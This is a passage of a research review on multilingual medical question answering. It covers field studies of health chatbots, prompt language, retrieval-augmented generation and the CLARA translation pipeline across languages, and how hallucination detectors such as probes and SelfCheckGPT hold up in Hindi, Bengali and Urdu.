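### Questions from patients and health workers

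People's messages to health chatbots differ from exam questions. *SIM-UT* (2026) reports that users of a respiratory screening chatbot in India often typed Hindi in Latin letters and mixed it with English, even when the interface used Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi. *MATRI* (2026) describes messages to a maternal health chatbot in India as short, vague and mixed across languages. That chatbot recognised 86.7% of the emergencies in a set of 150 test cases.

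*HEALTH-PARIKSHA* (Gumma, Raghunath and Sitaram, 2024) tested 24 models on 749 questions that cataract patients and their relatives had sent to a hospital's WhatsApp chatbot in India. The models answered using the same passages retrieved from hospital documents. GPT-4o graded their answers from 0 to 2 by comparing them with answers that doctors had approved. Scores for factual correctness were generally lower for questions in Hindi, Kannada, Tamil and Telugu than in English.

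This is weak evidence about the size of the gap. Only 83 questions were in the four Indian languages, including 14 in Telugu. Native speakers checked a sample, but they graded similarity of meaning to the approved answer, not factual correctness. Gumma and colleagues kept only questions for which doctors had approved GPT-4's original answer without changes, which excluded the questions GPT-4 had failed.

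Models misread some of the messages. One person asked "How long should saving not be done after surgery?", meaning shaving, and a model replied that saving should not be done after surgery. Another person asked in English when a patient could take "Karwat", a Hindi word for turning over in sleep, and one answer was about when to start cooking. Most models handled more familiar mixtures of languages, such as "kanna operation", in which *kanna* is Tamil for eye. Gumma and colleagues classed mixed-language messages by their main language, so the English scores include some of the difficulty of multilingual writing.

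For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) had 101 community health workers in Rwanda record questions in Kinyarwanda about typical patients. After nurses rejected incomplete or inaudible recordings and linguists corrected the transcripts, 5,609 questions remained. Clinical experts graded answers to about 500 of these from 1 to 5 on each of 11 criteria.

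Gemini 2 Flash, GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 scored on average 0.15 points lower in Kinyarwanda than in English, but still higher than local doctors and nurses. The gap between languages may partly reflect differences between the questions, because the graders saw 401 questions in English and a different set of 105 in Kinyarwanda. Meditron-70B, an older model related to Meditron3, averaged 3.99 in English but produced unusable text in Kinyarwanda.

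The models may also have outscored the clinicians partly because their answers were longer. The graders appeared to prefer the longer answers, and the clinicians lost marks mainly for leaving things out. But community organisations consulted for *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), a project on health chatbots in Indian languages, reported that health workers tended to want short answers, while patients preferred longer and more reassuring ones.

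Other field evidence is mainly opinion. Lima, Trocoli-couto and colleagues (2025), in *Spotlighting healthcare frontline workers´ perceptions on artificial intelligence across the globe*, analysed feedback from 191 participants in early pilot projects, mostly in Africa, Asia and Brazil. Most participants were enthusiastic, but reviewers in Pakistan criticised the Urdu in every model's answers, and a malaria project in Tanzania had trouble with Swahili idioms. In Brazil, models that summarised hospital records misread local shorthand. One expanded MCP, a Portuguese abbreviation for "medication according to prescription", into the name of a brain disorder.

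*MAM-AI* (2026) describes an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, where the people around them speak Swahili. Its developers had tested it only in English, and they say it needs a validated Swahili version before it can be used in the field. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* sets out a plan for observing Rwandan health workers in practice, but has no results yet.

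### Why the results conflict

The choice of model can't be the whole explanation. Meditron3-70B did better in most other languages than in English on rare diseases, but about 8 points worse in Arabic on exam questions. Both the language and the task had changed, from standard terms in languages such as German and Japanese to full questions in Arabic. (Abouzahir and colleagues also ran a compressed version of the model, which may have cost some accuracy.)

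Still, models differ greatly within a single language. In the Arabic test, only the newest model, DeepSeek-V3.2 from late 2025, had almost no gap. Results from older models therefore don't establish how large the gap in Arabic has to be.

The original language of the questions matters too. In *Performance of Large Language Models in the Non-English Context*, Yao, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o 600 questions from the Chinese medical licensing exam. It scored 83.8% in the original Chinese and 81.0% after translation into English. Wu and colleagues translated questions from English into Chinese, and the score was again slightly lower on the translated version. Translation errors could account for either difference. In the Arabic test, however, most models did better on the English translations, which nobody had checked. Errors in those translations may have hidden part of the gap between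 English and Arabic.

Very hard questions, like very easy ones, can hide a gap in accuracy between languages. GPT-4o failed to identify rare diseases in about two thirds of cases in every language tested. If a model doesn't recognise a disease in English, its accuracy can hardly fall further when the question is in Turkish.

Finally, the choice of grader can create or hide a difference between languages. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) compared five model judges with six clinicians on the Rwandan answers. Four of the five judges agreed less with the clinicians in Kinyarwanda than in English, although the change was uncertain for one of the four. GPT-5 graded more harshly in Kinyarwanda, and its average distance from the clinicians' scores grew by 0.12 points. MedGemma graded more leniently, and its distance grew by 0.24 points. These shifts are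 about as large as the 0.15-point gap that human graders found between the languages, so a study that relied on one model judge could report a gap twice as large, or none.

### What prompting changes

A developer can write a chatbot's instructions in English even when its users write in another language. *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Multilingual Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (Strasser, Anschuetz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether English instructions help, using 114 Swiss exam questions that professional translators had prepared in German, French and Italian. Five models answered each question ten times, with each round using English instructions once and instructions in the question's language once.

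Giving instructions in English rather than the question's language multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.81, which would raise a score of 70% to about 81%. The two Llama models did especially badly with French and Italian instructions, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which averaged 87% and 84%, did about equally well either way. The ten-token limit on answers may have exaggerated the effect, because a model that began with a phrase instead of a letter could run out of space.

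Strasser and colleagues took questions that the two best models had got wrong and asked them again in German, this time requesting an explanation and giving the instructions in either English or German. English instructions didn't help. Claude gave 13 wrong answers with English instructions and 8 with German ones, while GPT-4o gave 12 and 11. Two doctors and a final-year medical student reviewed the explanations and found that some errors had little to do with language. For example, Claude recommended an emergency centre for a toddler who had recovered from a first seizure with fever. The expected answer in Switzerland was a same-day visit to the family's doctor, which is not available everywhere.

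The study had no questions in English, so it shows only the effect of the instructions. In early trials, Abouzahir and colleagues also found that Arabic instructions gave lower scores, and they used English instructions throughout. Their Arabic results may therefore be better than those of a system that works entirely in Arabic.

Other common prompts were no more reliable. When Wu and colleagues told chatbots to answer as a committee of leading experts, accuracy fell from 95.3% to 91.5% in English and from 93.8% to 91.8% in Chinese. The prompt also allowed the chatbots to say they didn't know, which counted as an error. Asking for an explanation before the answer lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy from 62.9% to 45.9% in English but raised it slightly in Arabic, from 62.4% to 63.6%. A tight length limit may again have contributed.

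The vaccine questions can be used to compare gains as well as levels. These are the averages for the 13 models with three kinds of prompt.

| Prompt | English | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 85.0% | 90.3% | 79.9% |
| With worked examples | 86.9% | 90.2% | 81.8% |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 86.1% | 70.6% | 78.2% |

Worked examples added 1.9 points in both English and Chinese, although Chinese had started 5 points lower. A lower starting score therefore doesn't mean that a method will fail to transfer. Although Spanish started highest, step-by-step reasoning lowered its score by almost 20 points. That drop is the only reason Spanish averaged below English overall. Chen and colleagues suggest that such reasoning leads models to overgeneralise when a question calls for one precise rule, but that doesn't explain why it hurt Spanish so much more than the other two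 languages.

Wu and colleagues tried step-by-step reasoning only on questions that the chatbots had first got wrong, so their figures leave out any correct answers that it would have changed to wrong ones. It corrected 41 of 78 errors (53%) in English and 46 of 102 (45%) in Chinese. With so few errors, chance could easily produce that difference.

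## Retrieval for medical exam questions in six languages

Prompts can only draw out what a model learned in training. Retrieval adds outside text, so it might help most in languages where models have learned the least. However, most of the expert medical text it could add is in English.

### How medical retrieval works

A retrieval system splits a collection of documents into short passages. It turns each question into a search query and ranks the passages by how well they match it. It then places the highest-ranked passages before the question in the prompt, so the model can use them in its answer.

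The search can be hard when a question doesn't name the disease it is about. In one question from a Spanish medical exam, a 30-year-old man has small, raised purple spots on his shins and has repeatedly had blood in his urine. The candidate must pick the false statement about the disease they suspect, which is Berger's disease, a kidney disorder. A useful search would have to find passages about Berger's disease without being given its name. One of those passages would have to say that patients rarely lose large amounts of protein in their urine, because that fact identifies the false statement.

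*Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the retrieval toolkit MedRAG and MIRAGE, a benchmark of 7,663 English test questions. Later researchers have widely reused both. MedRAG's collection combines 23.9 million PubMed abstracts, 18 medical textbooks, the clinical reference StatPearls and Wikipedia. One of its search methods, BM25, looks for words shared by the query and the passage and gives rare words more weight. Another, MedCPT, uses embeddings to compare the meaning of the query and the passage. MedRAG merges the rankings from several methods by scoring each passage on how high it ranks in each. By default, it passes 32 passages to the model.

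All six models tested had a higher average score on MIRAGE with MedRAG. GPT-3.5's average rose from 60.7% to 71.6%, close to GPT-4's 73.4% without retrieval. But MIRAGE contains three sets of exam questions and two sets of questions about research findings, and the averages for the two kinds differ greatly.

| Model | Exams, no retrieval | Exams, MedRAG | Research, no retrieval | Research, MedRAG |
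|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81.1% | 78.9% | 62.0% | 81.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.4% | 66.7% | 55.1% | 78.8% |
| Mixtral | 64.8% | 64.1% | 56.4% | 77.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 49.3% | 47.5% | 51.7% | 62.2% |
| Meditron 70B | 54.5% | 55.9% | 60.9% | 66.6% |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 47.7% | 47.8% | 59.5% | 60.6% |

Nearly all the improvement came from the research questions. PubMed contains the abstracts that answer them, and for one of the two sets the search ranked the right passage first 79.6% of the time. Exam questions have no such source, and GPT-4 did worse with retrieval than without it on all three exam sets.

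### The first multilingual test

*MedExpQA* (Alonso, Oronoz and Agerri, 2024) uses 622 questions from the exam that Spanish doctors sit before specialist training. Volunteer doctors had written explanations of the answers, and the questions and explanations were also available in English, French and Italian. Alonso and colleagues kept 125 questions for testing and gave four models, with 7 or 13 billion parameters, English passages found with MedRAG.

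Retrieval helped little in any language. Only five of 64 comparisons showed a statistically significant gain (three, according to another part of the article), all of them in models without extra training. After training on similar exam questions, the models averaged 57.7% without retrieval, 55.4% with seven retrieved passages and 54.4% with up to 32.

Scores were much higher with the doctors' explanations than with retrieved passages, even after GPT-4 had removed the phrases that gave away the answer. In Spanish, the trained version of BioMistral, a medical model, scored 58.4% with no added text, 57.6% with retrieved passages and 82.4% with the edited explanations. The explanations discuss the specific options in each question, so no search could be expected to match them. But the result shows that a small model could use good evidence in Spanish.

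### Adding Basque and Kazakh

Yeginbergen, Oronoz and Agerri (2026), in *Effects of Cross-lingual Evidence in Multilingual Medical Question Answering*, used the same 125 questions and added versions in Basque and Kazakh. Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated the questions and native speakers revised the translations. Nine open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 8 to 72 billion parameters, answered each question without documents and then with ten documents. These models are much weaker than today's strongest.

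The documents came from three kinds of source. The first was MedRAG's collection of expert and reference texts, in English. The second was the web, which Yeginbergen and colleagues searched through two services, Cohere and Google. Llama 3.3 wrote ten search queries per question, which were meant to describe the case without pointing to the answer. The third was text that a language model generated without retrieval in reply to the same queries. For the web and the model-written text, they tried English, the language of the question, and an even mix of the two.

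These are the average scores of the nine models with web documents from Cohere, which gave slightly better results than Google overall.

| Language of the question | No documents | Web, English | Web, question's language | Web, half and half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 76.0% | – | – |
| Spanish | 69.4% | 77.2% | 75.6% | 76.2% |
| French | 69.9% | 78.0% | 74.1% | 76.4% |
| Italian | 69.2% | 77.7% | 75.4% | 75.9% |
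| Basque | 55.6% | 68.2% | 60.0% | 76.0% |
| Kazakh | 54.4% | 66.9% | 48.2% | 75.7% |

(The article prints 40.4% for Kazakh with Kazakh documents, but the nine scores behind that figure average 48.2%.)

Retrieving English web documents raised accuracy by about 3 points in English, 8 in Spanish, French and Italian, and 12 to 13 in Basque and Kazakh. The gains were larger where accuracy had been lower, partly because there were more errors to correct. But retrieval also reduced errors by a larger share in the other five languages (26% to 28%) than in English (12%), so the method worked better in those languages by either measure. Accuracy in Basque and Kazakh still remained 8 to 9 points lower.

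Model-written text in English didn't help with English questions (72.5%), but it raised Basque to 66.2% and Kazakh to 64.2%, almost as far as the English web did. MedRAG's expert sources raised Basque and Kazakh to 63.8% and 62.5%. Much of what the models lacked in Basque seems to have been knowledge that a similar model could already write down in English, rather than new medical information. In the experiment with questions about Singaporean culture, models also did better when they reasoned in English first, which is consistent with this.

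Replacing half of the English documents with Basque or Kazakh ones raised accuracy by about 8 points, even though Basque documents alone helped little and Kazakh documents alone lowered accuracy. This result is the most striking and the hardest to explain. The mixture also helped when the documents came from other sources. The Basque average rose from 66.7% with English documents to 72.4% with the mixture when using Google, and from 66.2% to 70.4% when using model-written text. Kazakh showed the same pattern.

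In Basque, Qwen 2.5 72B scored 53.6% without documents, 65.6% with English ones, 59.2% with Basque ones and 81.6% with both, about the same as its score on the English version of the exam. This jump is odd, because in Spanish, French and Italian the mixture gave scores 1 to 2 points lower than English documents alone. The Basque documents may supply the terms that connect a Basque question to the English evidence. An unnoticed difference in set-up, such as more English in the instructions, could also produce such a jump. Yeginbergen and colleagues didn't test either explanation, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it in Basque health care.

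### How much 125 questions can show

Each of the 125 questions is worth 0.8 percentage points. For a model that scores 75%, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 125), or 3.9 points, so its true accuracy could easily be 7 points higher or lower. Comparing two scores on the same questions is somewhat more precise, because a hard question tends to be hard in both conditions. All nine models answered the same 125 questions, so averaging their scores reduces the error less than it would if each had answered different ones.

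The gains in Basque and Kazakh are large and consistent enough to remain convincing despite this. With English web documents, all nine models improved in Basque, and eight improved in Kazakh while one stayed the same. The 3-point gain in English is much less certain, because six models improved and three got worse.

Yeginbergen and colleagues report that every comparison with the baseline was significant at p < 0.001. At least one could not have been, because Llama 3.1 70B scored 72.8% in Kazakh both with English web documents and without any.

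Web searches may also have found pages containing the exam answers. The doctors who explained the answers belong to a project that comments on the exam online every year, and Yeginbergen and colleagues describe no filter to exclude such pages. Spanish searches would be the most likely to find them, but Spanish documents gave slightly worse results than English ones, so leaked answers probably don't explain the main pattern.

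A far larger test found no benefit from retrieval in Spanish or English. In *HEAD-QA v2*, Correa-Guillén, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2025) collected 12,751 questions from Spanish exams in medicine, nursing, pharmacy, psychology, biology and chemistry, and used Llama 3.1 to translate them into English. For each question, they retrieved two passages from English-language medical textbooks and gave the models the same passages with both the Spanish and English versions.

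| Model | English, no retrieval | English, retrieval | Spanish, no retrieval | Spanish, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 59.6% | 56.6% | 52.8% | 49.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.4% | 66.5% | 61.9% | 59.1% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 70.6% | 69.8% | 66.0% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.2% | 82.5% | 83.3% | 82.5% |

Seven of the eight scores fell, by similar amounts in English and Spanish, so a method's failure can carry over to another language, as its success can. In the smaller test, Llama 3.1 8B had gained 12 points in Spanish from MedRAG's passages. But it received ten documents there instead of two fragments, and it had more room to improve because it started from 50.4%, compared with 61.9% in this test. At least between English and Spanish, the choice of documents seems to matter more than the language of the question.

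### Do large models lose from retrieval?

Yeginbergen and colleagues write that retrieved evidence lowers accuracy by 2.4% on average in models with 70 billion parameters or more. They suggest that such models already know enough medicine and that the documents conflict with that knowledge. Their tables mostly don't support this. The next table shows how much retrieved documents change each large model's average score. Rows marked with an asterisk leave out English questions.

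| Documents | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| English, MedRAG's collection | +0.4 | +2.4 |
| English, web (Cohere) | +1.7 | +4.1 |
| English, web (Google)* | −0.2 | +1.0 |
| English, model-written | −0.4 | +2.4 |
| Question's language, web (Cohere)* | −1.8 | −4.3 |
| Question's language, web (Google)* | −2.1 | −0.6 |
| Question's language, model-written* | −2.7 | +1.3 |
| Half and half, web (Cohere)* | +2.2 | +11.2 |
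| Half and half, web (Google)* | +0.2 | +8.0 |
| Half and half, model-written* | −1.0 | +8.0 |

Both models lost accuracy only when given web documents in the question's language, by about 2 points on average. In the same article, web search raised both models' accuracy on each of three other sets of English medical questions, by 1.7 to 6.0 points.

Large models gained little in languages they already handled well. In English, Spanish, French and Italian together, English web documents raised Llama's accuracy from 79.6% to 81.6% and Qwen's from 81.6% to 81.8%. Qwen's larger gains came in Basque and Kazakh, where it had started below 60%. How much a model already knows in a given language therefore predicts its gain better than the model's size alone.

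Smaller models gained more overall. Across the six languages, English web documents added 11 to 15 points for the general models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and for Gemma 27B, but only 3 for Qwen3 32B. With those documents, Gemma 27B averaged 78.5%, about the same as Llama 70B without any (77.1%), which would be useful for a clinic that can only run a smaller model. However, *MRAG* (2026), a set of medical retrieval tests in English and Chinese, found that larger models benefited more.

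### Missing sources, poor matches and conflicting evidence

The shortage of medical sources affects Spanish and Italian as well as Basque. Ferrazzi, Soroa and Agerri (2025), in *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models*, counted the medical pages in Wikipedia. English had 33,859 pages with 81 million words, Spanish had 12,886 with 20 million, and Italian had 11,045 with 15 million. Only about 8,500 of the Spanish and Italian pages covered topics available in all three languages.

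Yeginbergen and colleagues found fewer web documents in Basque and Kazakh than in the other four languages. In English, Spanish, French and Italian, a Google query returned about nine documents on average, and almost no queries returned none. In Basque, the average was 2.5 documents and 55% of queries returned none, and in Kazakh it was 4.2 documents and 31%. Expert sources were even rarer outside English. About 19% of the material retrieved in English came from PubMed and 11% from Wikipedia, but each site's share was below 0.03% in the other languages.

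Retrieving documents can make a model less accurate. The fall in Kazakh with Cohere's Kazakh documents came mostly from the four Qwen models. Qwen3 32B dropped from 64.8% without documents to 35.2% with Cohere's, but scored 56.0% with Google's Kazakh documents. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 36.8% to 48.0% with Cohere's documents.

Medical documents are plentiful in English, but the search often picks the wrong ones. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), 18 medical experts examined retrieval for 200 English questions, half from patients and half in the style of US licensing exams. Of the 16 top-ranked passages per question, only 22% were relevant overall, and 15% for the exam questions. Together, the passages covered a third of the facts needed for a correct answer.

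The models then used the passages poorly. GPT-4o used about half of the relevant passages it received, and most of the passages it used were irrelevant. Its answers were up to 6% less factual with retrieval than without. These failures occurred in the language with the most source material, so translating more textbooks into Kazakh would not solve the whole problem.

One study filtered out irrelevant passages before the model saw them and rewrote each question into a better search query. Together, these steps improved Llama 3.1 8B by 12% on one difficult set of exam questions and 8.2% on another, and GPT-4o by 3.4% and 6.6%. *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026) also got its best results on US exam questions by rewriting queries and re-ranking the passages found. Both studies worked in English. Filtering depends on understanding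 the question and the passage, so it may well be less reliable in Basque.

Even a relevant passage can mislead a model if it is wrong. *RAG-Stress* (2026) took English and Chinese medical exam questions that models had answered correctly without retrieval, and supplied evidence for a wrong option. Search agents trained by reinforcement learning were misled most often, on about 40% of the English questions and 42% of the Chinese ones. Stricter instructions to rely on the evidence increased these errors by a similar amount in both languages. This weakness appears to carry over from English to Chinese, though the comparison is only approximate because the two languages had different questions. A retrieval system can't simply tell a model to ignore documents that contradict its answer, because retrieval is supposed to correct the model's mistakes.

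### CLARA: translating the question first

CLARA (Cross-Lingual Reflective Agentic system) combines retrieval with translation and several rounds of checking. Restrepo, Wu and colleagues (2025) built it for the multiple-choice questions about eye care in *Multi-OphthaLingua*. Ophthalmologists wrote the questions in Portuguese, drawing on Brazilian specialist exams. The team translated them by hand into English, Spanish, French, Filipino, Mandarin and Hindi, and native-speaking ophthalmologists reviewed each version.

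CLARA works through the following steps:

1. It translates the question into English.
2. It rates how certain it is about the translation and about the medical content.
3. It searches PubMed abstracts, textbooks and Wikipedia, and expands specialist terms with an eye-care dictionary.
4. It judges whether the retrieved passages are useful. If they aren't, it discards them and searches the web, for up to five rounds.
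5. If it still has nothing useful, it rewrites the question and returns to step 2.

The model then answers the translated question using whatever CLARA has collected. In step 3, each document's ordinary relevance score gets an addition:

RRᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼ · sim(qⱼ, dᵢ) + Σₖ wₖ · sim(jₖ, dᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the document, each qⱼ is a part of the question, each jₖ is the expanded definition of a specialist term, and "sim" measures similarity in meaning. The weights w depend on how uncertain CLARA is. Suppose an uncertain phrase has a weight of 0.7 and a similarity of 0.8 to a document, and a specialist term has a weight of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.6. The document's score then rises by 0.56 + 0.30 = 0.86. Documents that could clear up the uncertain parts of the question therefore move up the ranking.

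The table compares CLARA with simpler methods, all using GPT-4. "Translation" means translating the question into English and reasoning step by step.

| Method | English | Spanish | Portuguese | French | Filipino | Mandarin | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 63.4% | 65.2% | 61.6% | 62.8% | 51.8% | 52.4% | 50.6% |
| Web search | 68.9% | 65.2% | 65.9% | 64.0% | 56.8% | 54.3% | 59.8% |
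| Translation | 69.5% | 67.0% | 68.2% | 66.7% | 61.6% | 66.2% | 65.3% |
| CLARA | 72.2% | 70.7% | 71.8% | 69.8% | 67.1% | 70.2% | 68.4% |

CLARA raised accuracy in every language and reduced the largest gap with English from 12.8 points to 5.1. Web search alone widened some gaps because English gained more than most other languages. Mandarin, for instance, went from 11.0 points behind English to 14.6. With the weaker GPT-3.5, CLARA reduced the largest gap from 13.9 points to 7.9, but accuracy stayed below 54% in every language.

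Restrepo and colleagues report a set of 1,184 questions, but GPT-4's direct scores are all multiples of 1/164. Each language therefore probably had about 164 questions, and the total counts each language version separately. If so, the standard error of a single score would be about 4 points here too.

Restrepo and colleagues added the parts one at a time to see which mattered. The table shows how many points each addition contributed with GPT-4.

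| Part added | Filipino | Mandarin | Hindi | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | +9.8 | +13.8 | +14.7 | +3.9 |
| Web search | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| Basic retrieval | +0.7 | +1.8 | +1.9 | +1.6 |
| Retrieval that corrects poor results | +2.4 | +1.1 | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| Rest of CLARA | +2.2 | +0.9 | +0.5 | +0.3 |

Translation accounts for 64% of the total gain in Filipino, 78% in Mandarin and 83% in Hindi. The other steps together added 3 to 6 points, and most of their individual gains are too small to trust with so few questions. Retrieval might also have accounted for more of the total gain if the steps had been added in a different order.

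Translation itself may have helped a little less than these results suggest. The same step raised the English score by 3 or 6 points, depending on which of two published baselines one uses, although English questions need no translation. Something else must also have helped, perhaps a change in how the model was told to reason. If it helped equally in Hindi, translation would account for roughly 9 to 12 of the 14.7 points gained.

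Yeginbergen and colleagues didn't test whether translating their Basque and Kazakh questions into English would have worked better than searching. Alonso and colleagues raised that possibility in 2024, and Qwen 2.5 72B's scores make it look promising. The model scored 84.0% on the English version of the exam with no documents, compared with 65.6% on the Basque version with English web documents. Machine translation from Basque would lose some of that advantage, but it would still score higher than searching if it lost less than 18 points.

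## Hallucination detectors moved from English to other languages

Neither retrieval nor translation removes every false answer, so a clinic that works in Bengali or Arabic would also want a detector to flag doubtful ones. The main tests of detectors across languages have used general-knowledge questions instead of medical ones. In them, detectors trained on labelled answers in the user's language worked fairly well, while those trained only on English answers were much less reliable.

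### How probes and SelfCheckGPT work

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer it represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, which change from layer to layer as the model works out its next word. A probe takes some of these numbers and estimates the chance that the answer is false. Researchers build one in four steps:

1. They put many questions to the model and record its internal numbers as it answers.
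2. They label each answer true or false, usually by comparing it with a reference answer.
3. They train a small classifier on most of the labelled answers, leaving the model itself unchanged.
4. They test the classifier on the remaining answers.

The simplest classifier multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. Running a trained probe adds little computation because the model has to compute the numbers anyway. But a probe needs access to the model's internals, so outside users of ChatGPT or Claude can't build one.

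*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) proposed a form of repeated sampling, which needs neither labels nor access to the model's internals. The model gives its main answer at temperature zero, then answers the same question up to 20 more times with some randomness.

Manakul and colleagues compared five ways of measuring agreement. The most accurate uses a language model to judge whether each extra answer supports a given sentence of the main one. If 15 of 20 extra answers don't support it, the sentence gets a suspicion score of 0.75. Another uses a smaller model trained to recognise contradictions. The one that needs the least computation counts words, and treats a sentence as suspect if it contains a word that rarely appears in the other answers.

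The test used 238 English Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3, mostly about individual people. Annotators found 73% of the 1,908 sentences at least partly wrong, so a random ranking would score 73.0 on the measure used, the area under the precision-recall curve. Asking a language model scored 93.4, the contradiction model 92.5 and word counting 85.6. GPT-3's own probability for the least likely token in each sentence scored 87.5, slightly better than word counting, but it was worse at picking out correct sentences and at ranking whole passages by accuracy. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) compared individual facts instead of whole sentences and reports that this made hallucinations easier to correct.

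### The same facts in five languages

In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) asked four open models the same questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. When asked for the capital of Irion County, Llama 3.3 70B correctly answered Mertzon in English and German, but answered Albemarle in Hindi and Harbor Beach in Bengali.

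The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to translate about 7,400 such questions on capitals, countries and official languages, and judged about 90% of a sample of the translations correct. They added about 5,000 multiple-choice questions in science and the humanities from an existing translated collection, which did not include Urdu. The other models were Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B. The researchers counted an answer to a factual question as true if it contained the reference answer, a rule that sometimes mislabels answers.

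The probes used numbers from each model's last layer, recorded as the model produced the first token of its answer. One version used numbers from the attention mechanism, which combines information from different tokens, and another used numbers from the fully connected part of the layer. The main experiment used a separate probe for each combination of language, model and question set, trained on 80% of the answers and tested on the rest.

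The table gives averages over the four models, using the fully connected version. AUROC is multiplied by 100, so guessing scores 50.

| Question set | Accuracy: English | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu | AUROC: English | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 77 | 32 | 28 | 26 | 79 | 71 | 74 | 70 |
| Countries | 78 | 34 | 28 | 27 | 84 | 76 | 82 | 79 |
| Official languages | 81 | 41 | 31 | 38 | 83 | 83 | 82 | 86 |
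| Science | 61 | 42 | 42 | – | 80 | 70 | 66 | – |
| Humanities | 66 | 46 | 42 | – | 79 | 66 | 62 | – |

On the three factual sets, accuracy in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu was 49 to 66% lower than in English. The probes' AUROC changed far less, ranging from 11% lower to 4% higher. The two drops were closer in size on the multiple-choice questions, where accuracy was 30 to 36% lower and AUROC was 12 to 22% lower.

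Some of these AUROC figures rest on few true answers. Mistral 7B got only 5% of the country questions right in Bengali, which leaves about 25 true answers in a test set of 500. When Datta and colleagues repeated the training with 20 different random splits, the AUROC had a standard deviation of about 5 points in that case, compared with about 2 in most others.

They also tested SelfCheckGPT, in the version that counts words. For each answer, it computes

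score = 1 − exp((1/J) Σⱼ log pⱼ)

where J is the number of words in the main answer and pⱼ is how often word j appears across all the answers. Suppose the main answer is the single word "Mertzon" and 17 of 20 further answers are the same. The word then makes up 18 of 21 answers, so the score is 1 − 18/21, or 0.14. If only one further answer matched, the score would be 0.90. (The article describes high scores as a sign of consistency, but by this formula they are a sign of disagreement.)

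SelfCheckGPT's average AUROC on capitals was 74 in English and 65 to 67 in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. On countries it was 76 in English and 63 to 68 in the other three languages, and on the multiple-choice questions it was close to guessing in Hindi and Bengali, at 53 or 54. Counting words may work poorly in these languages because names often have several accepted spellings. Hindi writers can spell the town of Vandalia in at least two ways, and a model that switched between them would look inconsistent. Semantic entropy partly avoids this problem by grouping answers by meaning, but on average it also did worse than the probes on every question set in every language.

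This comparison favours the probes. They used roughly 2,000 labelled answers for each language and question set, while the sampling methods used none, and the version of SelfCheckGPT tested was less accurate than the method's two best versions. The SelfCheckGPT results also look unstable. When Datta and colleagues used 10, 15 and 20 extra answers, Mistral 7B's AUROC on English capitals averaged 58, with a reported standard error of 14, compared with 71 in the main results, although they write that the number of extra answers made very little difference.

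### Is it fair to compare accuracy with AUROC?

To compare the two kinds of decline, Datta and colleagues defined the Task Performance to Hallucination Ratio (TPHR). For a language L, it is

TPHR(L) = log₁₀( |accuracy in English − accuracy in L| / |AUROC in English − AUROC in L| )

For Llama 3.3 70B on capitals, accuracy fell 49 points, from 86% in English to 37% in Bengali. The fully connected probe's AUROC fell 11 points, from 80 to 69. The TPHR is therefore log₁₀(49/11), or about 0.65, so accuracy changed about four and a half times as much as AUROC. A TPHR of 0 means that both changed equally, and 1 means that accuracy changed ten times as much.

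The ratio can mislead when AUROC hardly changes. For Mistral Small on Bengali capitals, accuracy fell by 51 points and AUROC rose by 1, giving a TPHR of 1.71. A 2-point change in AUROC would have lowered the TPHR to 1.41, even though a 1-point difference is within the noise. If AUROC doesn't change, the ratio is undefined. And because the formula uses only the size of each change, a rise in AUROC gives the same result as an equal fall. On countries in German, Mistral Small's AUROC rose from 86 to 94, giving a TPHR of 0.54, the same as if it had fallen from 86 to 78.

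A larger problem is that accuracy can fall to 0%, while a detector that only guesses still has an AUROC of about 50. In the Llama example, accuracy lost 57% of its English value. The probe's AUROC fell from 30 points above guessing to 19 above, a loss of 37% of its useful signal. Calculated from the raw AUROC, the loss is only 14%. The probe still held up better than accuracy, but by a much smaller margin than the TPHR shows.

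The same correction matters more for the multiple-choice questions, because guessing among four options gives an accuracy of 25%. The next table shows how much of the English performance above guessing was lost in Bengali, calculated from the earlier averages and assuming that guessing would score zero on free-text facts.

| Question set | Accuracy lost | AUROC lost |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 64% | 17% |
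| Countries | 64% | 6% |
| Official languages | 62% | 3% |
| Science | 53% | 47% |
| Humanities | 59% | 59% |

The main finding still clearly holds for short facts after the correction, but it mostly disappears for multiple-choice questions in Bengali, because the probes' performance fell about as much as the models' did.

Lucky guesses probably explain part of this difference. Mistral 7B got 23% of the science questions right in Bengali, slightly less than chance, and its probe scored 52. If the model was guessing, its internal activity could not have shown which answers would be right. A guess at the capital of an obscure county is almost never right by luck, so a correct answer there is much better evidence of knowledge. Medical exams are usually multiple choice, so the science and humanities results may better indicate how a probe would do on them.

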